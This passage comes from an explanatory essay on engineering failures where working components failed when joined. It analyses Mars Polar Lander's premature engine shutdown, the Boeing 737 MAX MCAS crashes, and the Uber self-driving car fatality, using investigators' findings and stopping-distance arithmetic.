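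The engineers who wrote the software specification from these requirements left out only that sentence. Their specification required the software to check the sensors throughout the descent, whether or not engine shutdown was enabled, and to declare a landing after two consecutive positive readings from any sensor marked good.

The code arguably did what that document specified. It declared a landing after two consecutive positive readings from a sensor it had marked good, and the document did not require the readings to be recent. The Board called the result a software error, which is right if the code is judged by what the spacecraft's designers intended. Ladkin objects that in cases like this the label depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the component.

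Including the sentence might not have prevented the fault. A programmer could have taken "use" to mean deciding to stop the engines, and the code did wait until 40 metres to make that decision. The Board's wording is consistent with this doubt. The Board wrote that a test of the rule against early use "could" have caught the fault, but that a unit test "would" have caught it if the software specification had explicitly required protection from the legs' false signals.

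Some people on the project knew about those signals, which had appeared in a test of the legs on 16 June 1997. Engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line on 30 June, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there, and nobody raised the matter. The Board wrote that the behaviour "was understood", but found that the software designers and systems engineers were unaware of it. It suspected that the mechanical engineers had not passed on their results in time. It also suggested that a systems engineer who did hear of the signals might have thought the altitude rule already dealt with the problem, a reasonable belief for anyone who had read only the spacecraft's requirements.

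The software's design assumed that a touchdown sensor would turn on only when the lander touched down, or stay on permanently if it failed. But the sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs opened. This became dangerous because the software started sampling the sensors early and let a signal from one leg stop the engines, though each decision was sensible separately.

### The leg test that engineers did not repeat

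On 4 June 1998 engineers opened the legs on the assembled spacecraft while the touchdown software was running, which tested the real legs, sensors and code together. The software registered nothing, either then or when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing. The second result revealed that the sensors had been wired incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so their signals never reached the software.

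Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the software detected a touchdown. But only the leg deployment test could show that the sensors also sent false touchdown signals when the legs opened. Technicians had run that test once, with the sensors effectively disconnected, and they did not repeat it.

The Board said that repeating the test "might" have found the fault. Its caution seems right, because the false signal would have had no visible effect until something enabled the shutdown. To notice it, engineers would have needed to inspect the stored indicator after the legs opened or continue the simulated descent to 40 metres. The Board recommended that projects rerun any important test spoiled by a configuration error once they have fixed the error.

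JPL had another opportunity to catch the problem shortly before the landing. In September 1999 it had lost the lander's sister craft, Mars Climate Orbiter, after Lockheed Martin supplied navigation data in English units instead of metric ones. More than 50 senior JPL specialists then analysed the lander's descent with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to its possible causes. They listed a premature touchdown signal among those causes, but had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described how the software worked and how engineers had tested it. They issued their report on 1 December, two days before the landing.

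Engineers found the fault by accident in January 2000. During a test run on the 2001 lander, one of them pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. Later in the run the engines shut down prematurely, which led to an analysis of the code. The earlier test of a jammed sensor had kept the signal on continuously, but nobody had tested a signal that came and went, as the legs' false signals did.

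## How did one sensor come to push the 737 MAX's nose down?

A false sensor signal probably destroyed Mars Polar Lander, and false signals also set off the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates aviation accidents. This time investigators had flight recorders, and the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, follows the Lion Air flight almost second by second.

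On both flights, a sensor on the left side of the nose falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to losing lift. A flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down at low altitude.

### What MCAS was for

The sensor is a small vane that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle until the wing stalls and loses lift. Regulations don't allow the controls to get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, since that would make it easier to pull the nose up further by mistake. The MAX had larger engines than previous 737s and redesigned engine housings, and Boeing's tests and analysis indicated that these would probably make the controls too light at high angles of attack. To correct this, Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS. It also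 wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators, hinged surfaces on the stabilizer. They can also trim the plane, which means pivoting the whole stabilizer with thumb switches so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing.

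MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. It then moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, and moved it back when the angle had dropped. A pilot could interrupt MCAS at any time with the thumb switches, but this also reset it, and it started again if the angle still read high five seconds later.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column cut off any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this cut-off whenever MCAS was active.

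The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers, but only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. The left computer ran MCAS on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft needed more help at low speeds, and in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low Mach numbers (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low Mach, falling to 0.65 degrees at high Mach.

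A larger movement makes sense at lower speed, because the force on a tail surface grows with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the tail needs four times the angle to produce the same force, and 2.5 degrees is about four times 0.6. But an aircraft at a low Mach number can still have a great deal of force on its tail near the ground, where the air is dense. The Lion Air aircraft passed 300 knots within three minutes of take-off, which was only about Mach 0.5. A movement sized for slow flight would have had a much stronger effect at that speed.

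### How Boeing rated a false activation

In late 2012 Boeing's pilots tested unwanted MCAS activations in a full-motion simulator. For normal flight Boeing rated the hazard "Major", the second-lowest of four classes (Minor, Major, Hazardous, Catastrophic), which covers failures that may reduce control or add to the crew's workload. Manufacturers must trace the effects of each part's failure, or build a fault tree like the one JPL drew for its lander, only for the two higher classes, and Boeing did neither for this hazard.

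The class also set the acceptable failure rate, which is about one in 100,000 flight hours for a Major condition and one in 10 million for a Hazardous one. Boeing reported 25 false stall warnings, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s. That gives

25 / 240,000,000 ≈ 1 in 10 million per flight hour

A single sensor was therefore about a hundred times more reliable than a Major rating required, but barely reliable enough for a Hazardous one. KNKT calculates a failure rate ten times higher for the MAX, but from one failure in a young fleet, which is very weak evidence. KNKT also holds that a Hazardous condition should not depend on one sensor at all. The decision to use one sensor depended on the Major rating, which in turn depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond.

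Following guidance from the FAA, the American regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, hold the nose up with the column, promptly trim away the force, and use memorised procedures if needed. It also assumed they would respond within three seconds. KNKT points out that the required probability analysis leaves out human error, even though the crew is often the safeguard.

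The higher limit changed what those three seconds were worth. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees per second. Under the first design it reached its limit in

0.6 / 0.27 ≈ 2.2 seconds

so even a slow pilot faced the same small movement as a quick one. Under the second it could run for

2.5 / 0.27 ≈ 9.3 seconds

and a late response cost up to three times as much as a punctual one.

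Boeing reviewed the rating after the change and kept it, reasoning that the high-speed cases were the severe ones and had hardly changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether anyone flew the 2.5-degree case in the simulator. One passage describes a low-speed evaluation that Boeing rated Minor, but another states that Boeing never simulated 2.5 degrees.

On either account, Boeing's team moved the simulated stabilizer directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor that would have caused the movement in flight, so the pilots did not get the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. Engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim out each one as it happened.

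### A sensor that was 21 degrees wrong

Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop, overhauled the Lion Air sensor in November 2017. The shop calibrated sensors with an instrument that could show either the true angle or the angle relative to a chosen offset. In a later trial, investigators left the instrument in relative mode and produced a sensor that was 25 degrees wrong and still passed every test in the repair manual. Each sensor contains two electrical devices that measure the vane's angle, and the error was the same in both, so comparing them would not have revealed it. KNKT thinks this may be how the Lion Air sensor acquired its error but does not claim to have proved it.

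Lion Air's maintenance company fitted the sensor in Denpasar on 28 October to replace one that had been failing intermittently. The installation test requires an engineer to move the vane to three positions and check the readings. The engineer recorded no values but said the sensor had passed, and the photographs offered as evidence came from a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing ran the test on a sensor that was 33 degrees off, the sensor did not pass.

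That evening another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. MCAS activated 12 times in 3 minutes 40 seconds before they recognised that the stabilizer was moving by itself and cut its electric power with two switches beside the thrust levers. They landed safely. The captain reported that speed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a warning light had come on, but did not mention the stall warning or the use of the switches. The engineer in Jakarta therefore flushed the air-pressure system, cleaned a connector, and released the aircraft for its morning flight.

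### Lion Air 610

As the nose wheel left the runway, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and ran for most of the flight. Messages showed that the captain's and first officer's speed readings differed, and then that their altitude readings did too. The first officer asked whether the captain intended to return to the airport, but the captain didn't answer.

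MCAS could not act while the flaps were out. About two minutes after take-off the crew finished retracting them, and MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the cockpit indicator. A unit is one degree, and zero is the nose-down stop. The captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, well within the time Boeing had assumed, but he did not use the thumb switches until MCAS had stopped. KNKT attributes this to pilots responding to the force on the column, not to MCAS.

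The crew extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS, and retracted them two minutes later without any recorded discussion. In the next five and a quarter minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. He had to hold the trim switch for longer than MCAS had run. In one case, MCAS moved the trim from 6.19 to 4.67 units in six seconds, and he needed eight seconds to restore it.

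Meanwhile the first officer looked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed and then read it aloud, but it did not deal with the stabilizer. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the flight had a control problem, kept sending new headings.

Then the captain asked the first officer to fly, without mentioning how much trimming it took. The last minute went like this:

| Time (UTC) | MCAS active | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim recorded (units) | Pull on column |
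|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | not given |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 42 kg |
| 23:31:53 | until the recording ended | none | not given | not given |

The regulations allow a two-handed pull of 34 kilograms for a short time. By 23:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 3,000 metres a minute.

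### How many activations use up the travel?

The stabilizer can turn 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction from the aircraft's centreline. If T is the travel left before the stop and a is the movement per activation, the number of uncorrected activations that reach the stop is T/a, rounded up:

| Starting point | Travel left (T) | Activations at 0.6° | Activations at 2.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizer level with the centreline | 4.2° | 7 | 2 |
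| Lion Air 610 when the first officer took over | 5.4° | 9 | 3 |

KNKT also gets two for the first row. The real aircraft had slightly more room because its stabilizer started from a nose-up setting.

MCAS started again only after a pilot had used the thumb switches, however, so a crew that never touched them would have faced a single movement of at most 2.5 degrees. The dangerous response was a short press, because it reset MCAS without fully undoing its movement. If each activation moves the stabilizer a degrees nose-down and the pilot restores only c, the stabilizer ends up a − c degrees further nose-down each time. MCAS ran for a total of 23 seconds and the first officer's presses totaled 10 seconds, and the trim fell by 5.1 units in less than 50 seconds.

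KNKT lists three ways a pilot could have kept MCAS's nose-down trim from building up. The pilot could have left the thumb switches alone, trimmed back completely each time, or cut power to the trim motor. A pilot who had never heard of MCAS had little reason to choose any of these over a quick press of the switches.

### One fault behind several wrong assumptions

Boeing's rating assumed that the one sensor in use would read correctly or, failing that, that the crew would face a single MCAS activation with no other alarms and would recognise the problem. One misaligned sensor gave a persistently false reading, which activated MCAS repeatedly. The same reading also set off the stick shaker and distorted the captain's speed and altitude readings, which kept the crew busy with the wrong problem. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer's movement without the accompanying alarms,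 much as Ariane 5's engineers had treated two identical units as if they would fail separately.

Boeing had analysed how false angle-of-attack readings could affect the cockpit displays. In that analysis, it found the failure of one sensor followed by an error in the other too improbable to worry about, but a false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

The remaining condition was that the pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS, because Boeing expected it to work in the background and considered the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer sufficient. Pilots learn to recognise a runaway as continuous movement, but MCAS stopped at its limit or whenever a pilot trimmed, then paused for five seconds. The noise of the stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheels, which spin beside the pilots when the stabilizer moves.

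A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped. Boeing intended it to be standard, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Lion Air had not bought the display. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020.

The sensor did not meet its specification, so this was partly a component failure. MCAS worked as designed, and the crash can be explained without a software bug.

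### Ethiopian 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer. Regulators elsewhere, including Ethiopia's, told airlines to pass Boeing's instructions on to pilots but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

Four months later, the left angle-of-attack reading on Ethiopian 302 went wrong shortly after take-off and the stick shaker started. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, an entry in the aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, describes four MCAS activations in a flight of about six minutes. The engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the pilots found it harder and finally impossible to oppose MCAS. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, when wreckage and satellite tracking data suggested a link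 to the first crash.

### What the redesign changed

FAA (2020), a summary of the regulator's review of the aircraft, pairs each problem with a correction. Set against the assumptions of the original design, the main changes are these:

| What had to be true before | What Boeing and the suppliers changed |
|---|---|
| The one sensor in use reads correctly | MCAS uses both sensors, with safeguards against activation by a faulty one |
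| MCAS acts once, or the crew fully undoes each action | One activation per high-angle event; the angle has to drop before another can happen |
| The crew can still hold the nose up after repeated activations | MCAS stops while the elevators still have enough movement to control the aircraft |
| The crew responds in time if a computer fault moves the stabilizer | A monitor across both computers detects and shuts down false commands |
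| The crew can work out that a sensor is wrong | The disagreement message works on every aircraft |
| Existing training is sufficient | Eight new or revised emergency procedures, and additional pilot training |
| Repairers and installers catch a misaligned sensor | An independent final check after repair, and a sensor test on every aircraft before it returned to service |

Comparing two sensors can reveal an error, but not which sensor is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, which can stay inactive when they disagree. Ariane's main computer could not do this because it needed attitude data to steer. The comparison would still miss an error if both sensors were wrong by a similar amount at the same time, as they might be if one shop had misaligned both. The new repair check makes that less likely, and the single activation and the limit on movement would reduce the harm.

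Boeing first concentrated on when MCAS would start and reset. The FAA then widened the review to the whole trim system and found another extremely rare computer fault that would have required pilots to act quickly. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how fast a crew carries out an emergency procedure. This removed the three-second assumption, which better training alone would have left in place.

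### Crews, mechanics and the Ethiopian report

KNKT criticised the unrecorded sensor test, the incomplete report from the previous flight, and the poor communication between the two pilots. The FAA notes that the existing installation test would have caught the misaligned sensor if the engineer had done it correctly. KNKT still concluded that "the aircraft design should not have allowed this situation."

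The Ethiopian investigation's final report, published in December 2022, blamed uncommanded inputs from MCAS. According to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023), the NTSB complained that the Ethiopian bureau had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures, and had not let it review the final text before publication. In its formal comments, the NTSB argued that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered the aircraft despite MCAS.

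In its comments, the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, wrote that the crew should have responded to the stick shaker by holding the column firmly, disengaging the autopilot and autothrottle, and lowering the nose, but did only the last. FlightGlobal reports that the captain instead tried to engage the autopilot below the airline's minimum height, which the BEA read as a possible sign of stress. The first officer had 300 hours of experience and seemed overwhelmed. According to a press release (BEA, 2023), exchanges over the draft began in January 2021 but did not lead to satisfactory changes.

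According to the Ethiopian report, quoted in Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators*, designers assume that crews can keep control and diagnose a problem quickly, but a sufficiently unusual situation can lead to "a total loss of understanding". The report adds that the stick shaker and the contradictory signals had damaged the crew's teamwork.

The French details matter because the autothrottle kept the thrust high, and the resulting speed increased the force on the mis-set tail. The NTSB may also be right that the crew could have recovered. But the Major rating required crews in general to respond correctly, within seconds, to a failure that nobody had shown them. Of the three crews known from these investigations to have faced it, one recovered, after 12 activations, and two did not. After examining Boeing's original safety assessments of MCAS, the NTSB had sent the FAA seven recommendations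 because it was concerned that manufacturers were still using the same process.

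## Why did Uber's test vehicle detect a pedestrian and not brake?

Uber relied on a person in the driver's seat to correct its self-driving cars during tests on public roads, much as Boeing relied on pilots to correct MCAS errors within seconds. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 metres away, but never braked hard.

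Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors, computers and software to a Volvo XC90. A perception stage detected objects and labelled them, a prediction stage forecast their paths, and a planning stage chose the car's speed and steering. *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for AI-based systems, notes that Uber used learned components (software trained on data) to classify objects and predict their movement. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from data the car recorded and Uber supplied. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

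### The last six seconds

The car was in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the left. The system labelled unknown objects "other."

| Seconds to impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Planner's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
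| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane | Plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
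| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; emergency; holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Not given | Not given | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

Until 0.2 seconds before the impact, the car was slowing only because its route turned right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

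### How changing labels erased her movement

The prediction stage combined two kinds of information. One was a goal typical of the object's label, such as travelling along a lane. The other was the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Four rules governed the result:

- When an object's label changed, the software discarded its tracking history.
- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally received the goal of moving along that lane.
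- An "other" object had no goal. The software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could forecast a crossing from her measured speed for as long as it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

The sensors detected Herzberg throughout as she walked steadily across the road. But each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier movement and usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a forecast, the software assumed she was following the lane and predicted that she would move up the road instead of across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it again assumed that she was stationary, so it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking.

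The lost history doesn't fully explain the failure to brake. The NTSB's table lists only changes, so the bicycle label apparently held from 2.6 seconds until 1.5 seconds before impact. By the end of that period the software had about a second of history, yet it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. She crossed that lane, which is 4.1 metres wide, in roughly 2.4 seconds, so she must have moved well over a metre sideways in that time. The software's failure to consider that somebody might cross there may have mattered as much as the lost history.

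The NTSB gives two accounts of why the system never labelled her a pedestrian. In one passage, it says the reason was that she was not near a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* likewise reported that the system could classify people as pedestrians only near crosswalks. In its later analysis, the NTSB says that the system could identify pedestrians elsewhere but didn't expect them to cross. The second account fits the software better, because the software had a rule for forecasting a pedestrian's path away from a crosswalk, which would have had no use if it couldn't identify pedestrians there.

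This was a mismatch between the perception stage, which supplied its best label at each moment, and the prediction stage, which needed a label that lasted. *Perception Simplex* (2022) argues that a car can avoid hitting an obstacle without classifying it, although labels help with forecasting and planning. Uber's software had already detected an obstacle and located it.

### A second without braking

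Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over.

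Uber told the investigators that it feared false alarms, which could have made the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to. That was a reasonable worry. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not report whether unnecessary braking had caused any of these.

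Once that second had passed, the car braked up to the two limits if doing so could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

The first of these outcomes, full braking, was almost impossible when the danger was real. Suppression began only when the car already needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later it would be closer and need still more. The car could brake fully only if the hazard had eased, for example because the person had moved on. If someone stayed in the way, the system was designed to give an alert and slow the car gently.

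### How much road did the car need?

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop and covers v²/2a metres. At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, and at Uber's limit of 7:

20 / 7 ≈ 2.9 seconds, and 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

The jerk limit made this worse, because the brakes needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. In that time the car would lose 4.9 metres per second of speed and travel 25.7 metres. Stopping from the remaining 15.1 metres per second would take another 2.2 seconds and 16.3 metres. The totals are in the third row of this table:

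| Braking from 20 metres per second | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Time to cover that distance without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 g at once, the car's physical limit on that road | 2.2 s | 22 m | 1.1 s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 2.9 s | 29 m | 1.4 s |
| 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³ | 3.6 s | 42 m | 2.1 s |
| The same, after a one-second wait | 4.6 s | 62 m | 3.1 s |

The last column is the one to compare with the 1.2 seconds that remained, because a braking car takes longer to reach the same point. To stop within its braking limits, Uber's software had to recognise the emergency at least 2.1 seconds before impact, or 3.1 seconds if it waited a second before braking. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was 107 metres from Herzberg when the software first detected her, more than enough distance to stop even in the slowest case.

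At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 43.2 mph and, based on the recorded speeds, had about 22 metres left. Braking at its physical limit from that speed takes just under 21 metres, so it could have stopped in time only if the brakes had reached full force almost immediately, which real brakes don't do.

If the software had started braking at that moment but kept to its braking limits, the car would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Removing the one-second wait alone would therefore not have changed much, because the jerk limit kept the brakes weak for most of the remaining time. These speeds are calculated as if she were standing still, but she was walking, so a car that arrived slightly later might have missed her without stopping.

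### The brakes Volvo had already fitted

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, a system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver of a collision, and then brake by itself. It was active whenever a person drove the car and switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took control.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for turning off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to obey if both systems ordered braking. Each system worked when used alone. Volvo had given Uber the access to turn its system off, and doing so broke no federal standard because the standards did not require automatic emergency braking.

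After the crash, Volvo simulated how City Safety would have responded, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised an emergency. In 17 of the 20 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

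Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably optimistic. They also fit poorly with City Safety's published limits. The system worked for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed 1.4 seconds before impact, and could reduce speed by at most 28 mph, which would have left the car travelling at about 16 mph. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, provided better evidence by recreating the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB concluded that City Safety might have prevented the crash or at least reduced its severity.

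Uber's driving system was therefore worse in some respects than the Volvo system it replaced. It had a lower braking limit, and it would not brake just to soften a collision. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its functions removed a layer of protection.

### The person who had to notice

That left emergency braking to the operator. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and step in to avoid collisions. In the language of contracts, she guaranteed that she would recognise a hazard and brake in time, and the rest of the emergency design assumed she would.

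The software alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum reported that the car alerted her when suppression began, but the final report says that it gave no alert at that point. An operator watching the road would have had to work out for herself that the car was not going to brake. The NTSB also notes that Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, which left them to judge how long to wait.

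An attentive driver could probably still have avoided the crash. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car saw a colleague in dark clothing, with a bicycle, from 194 metres away. Allowing for the car coming out of a bend, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The estimate seems cautious, because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds of a maximum-effort stop from the time available. The car would have taken longer to reach her while braking, so by the distances above the driver could have waited nearly a second longer.

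The operator was looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact, too late to stop.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the driving environment and the driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It named three contributing factors at Uber, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: poor procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate way to counter automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It added that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department had not supervised automated vehicle testing enough.

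None of these statements mentions the discarded history or the suppression of braking. The NTSB addressed them in its separate findings, where it concluded that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its system's known limits and that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing more dangerous. A probable cause has to be short, and this one focuses on the last person who could have prevented the crash.

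Her inattention was also predictable. The NTSB cites research in several industries showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. She had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Boeing had at least tested how pilots would respond to MCAS, but the NTSB describes no comparable test of whether a lone operator could stay alert on a route that usually went well.

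Uber knew that people crossed between junctions. Its three-week training course for operators included moving dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Its cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. But its software had no goal for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the company relied on the operators as the main safeguard.

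### Was this an integration accident?

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems that act on their own, attributes the crash to a breakdown between perceiving and acting, made worse by weak oversight. Marquette Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) instead says that the NTSB's report reveals "obvious programming missteps". Macrae (2021), in *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems*, analysed the public investigation reports and sorted the causes into technology and four other areas: structural, organisational, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) quotes the NTSB's chairman, who described the crash as the last link in a long chain of Uber's actions and decisions.

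The crash is a less clear case than Ariane 5 of working components failing when joined, because the operator broke her instructions and the perception stage kept mislabelling a pedestrian. Marquette Law School has a point about the lack of any provision for people crossing mid-road, which looks like an omission inside one company's software that could be found without comparing two firms' documents.

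Wrong labels were normal, however. The NTSB says that identifying objects is challenging for any driving system and that developers should plan for its limits. A prediction stage that discards an object's history whenever its label changes will turn a small, expected error into a large one. As in Ladkin's objection, whether that counts as an interaction failure depends on where the analyst draws the boundary.

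Two of the faults are harder to explain away by redrawing the boundaries between components. In the first, the software relied on a person to act, but that person did not know this. In the second, two companies' braking systems each worked alone but could not run together, so neither company could have found the fault by testing only its own equipment.

Herzberg would probably have survived if the operator had been attentive, the Volvo's own automatic braking had been on, or the software had correctly forecast her path a few seconds earlier. It is therefore hard to say which fault was the cause, and an inquiry that stopped at the operator would leave the other faults in future cars.

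### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed most of the design decisions described above. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that Uber had planned some changes before the crash.

The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it, and the car now brakes even when braking can only reduce the impact. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, so braking reaches 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. By the same arithmetic as before, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before the crash would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 mph.

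Uber has since changed its cars so that City Safety stays on while its own system drives. It was able to solve the two conflicts that had justified switching City Safety off by moving its own radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority. Uber also put a second person back in each car and added cameras that detect when the driver looks away.

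Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the circumstances of the crash. It reported that the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked early enough to prevent the crash. That version contained other changes, so we can't tell from the result which of them mattered. Uber's engineers also already knew which situation the software had to handle.

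Uber said that removing suppression had not increased false alarms, but at the time it was testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car stops from 25 mph in about 9 metres, less than a third of the distance it needs from 45 mph. A test car would therefore seldom have had to brake hard for something far away and hard to identify. The problem that suppression was meant to solve may not have arisen often enough on that loop to show whether Uber had solved it.

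## What would the skipped tests of Hubble, Genesis and Starliner have shown?

Uber's tests at 25 mph were weak evidence about driving at 45. Spacecraft engineers have a rule against this kind of gap, called "test as you fly". It requires them to run the system before launch in the same configuration, in the same order and under the same conditions as in flight, and to justify every exception. *Lost in Translation* (Young and Novack, 2017), by two NASA contractors, uses the phrase for any test of the assembled system instead of its parts. The phrase was evidently familiar by 2004, when the board investigating the Genesis crash named one of its teams after it.

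In about 1968, according to Young and Novack, a test of the integrated Apollo lunar module showed that the descent engine would swivel the wrong way. Both the document that defined the interface and the simulators were wrong, so more simulation would not have found the error. In 1993 engineers hung the Delta Clipper rocket like a pendulum with its control loop closed and found a reversed sign.

On the four missions below, engineers left out such a test and relied on something else.

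### Hubble: one instrument and two warnings

The Hubble telescope's main mirror is 2.4 metres wide and slightly deeper than a sphere, which makes it harder to test than a spherical mirror. Its maker, Perkin-Elmer, therefore used a null corrector, an optical device that makes a correctly shaped mirror look spherical in the test. Perkin-Elmer's device contained two small mirrors and a lens. Opticians used it as a template, polishing the main mirror until it matched.

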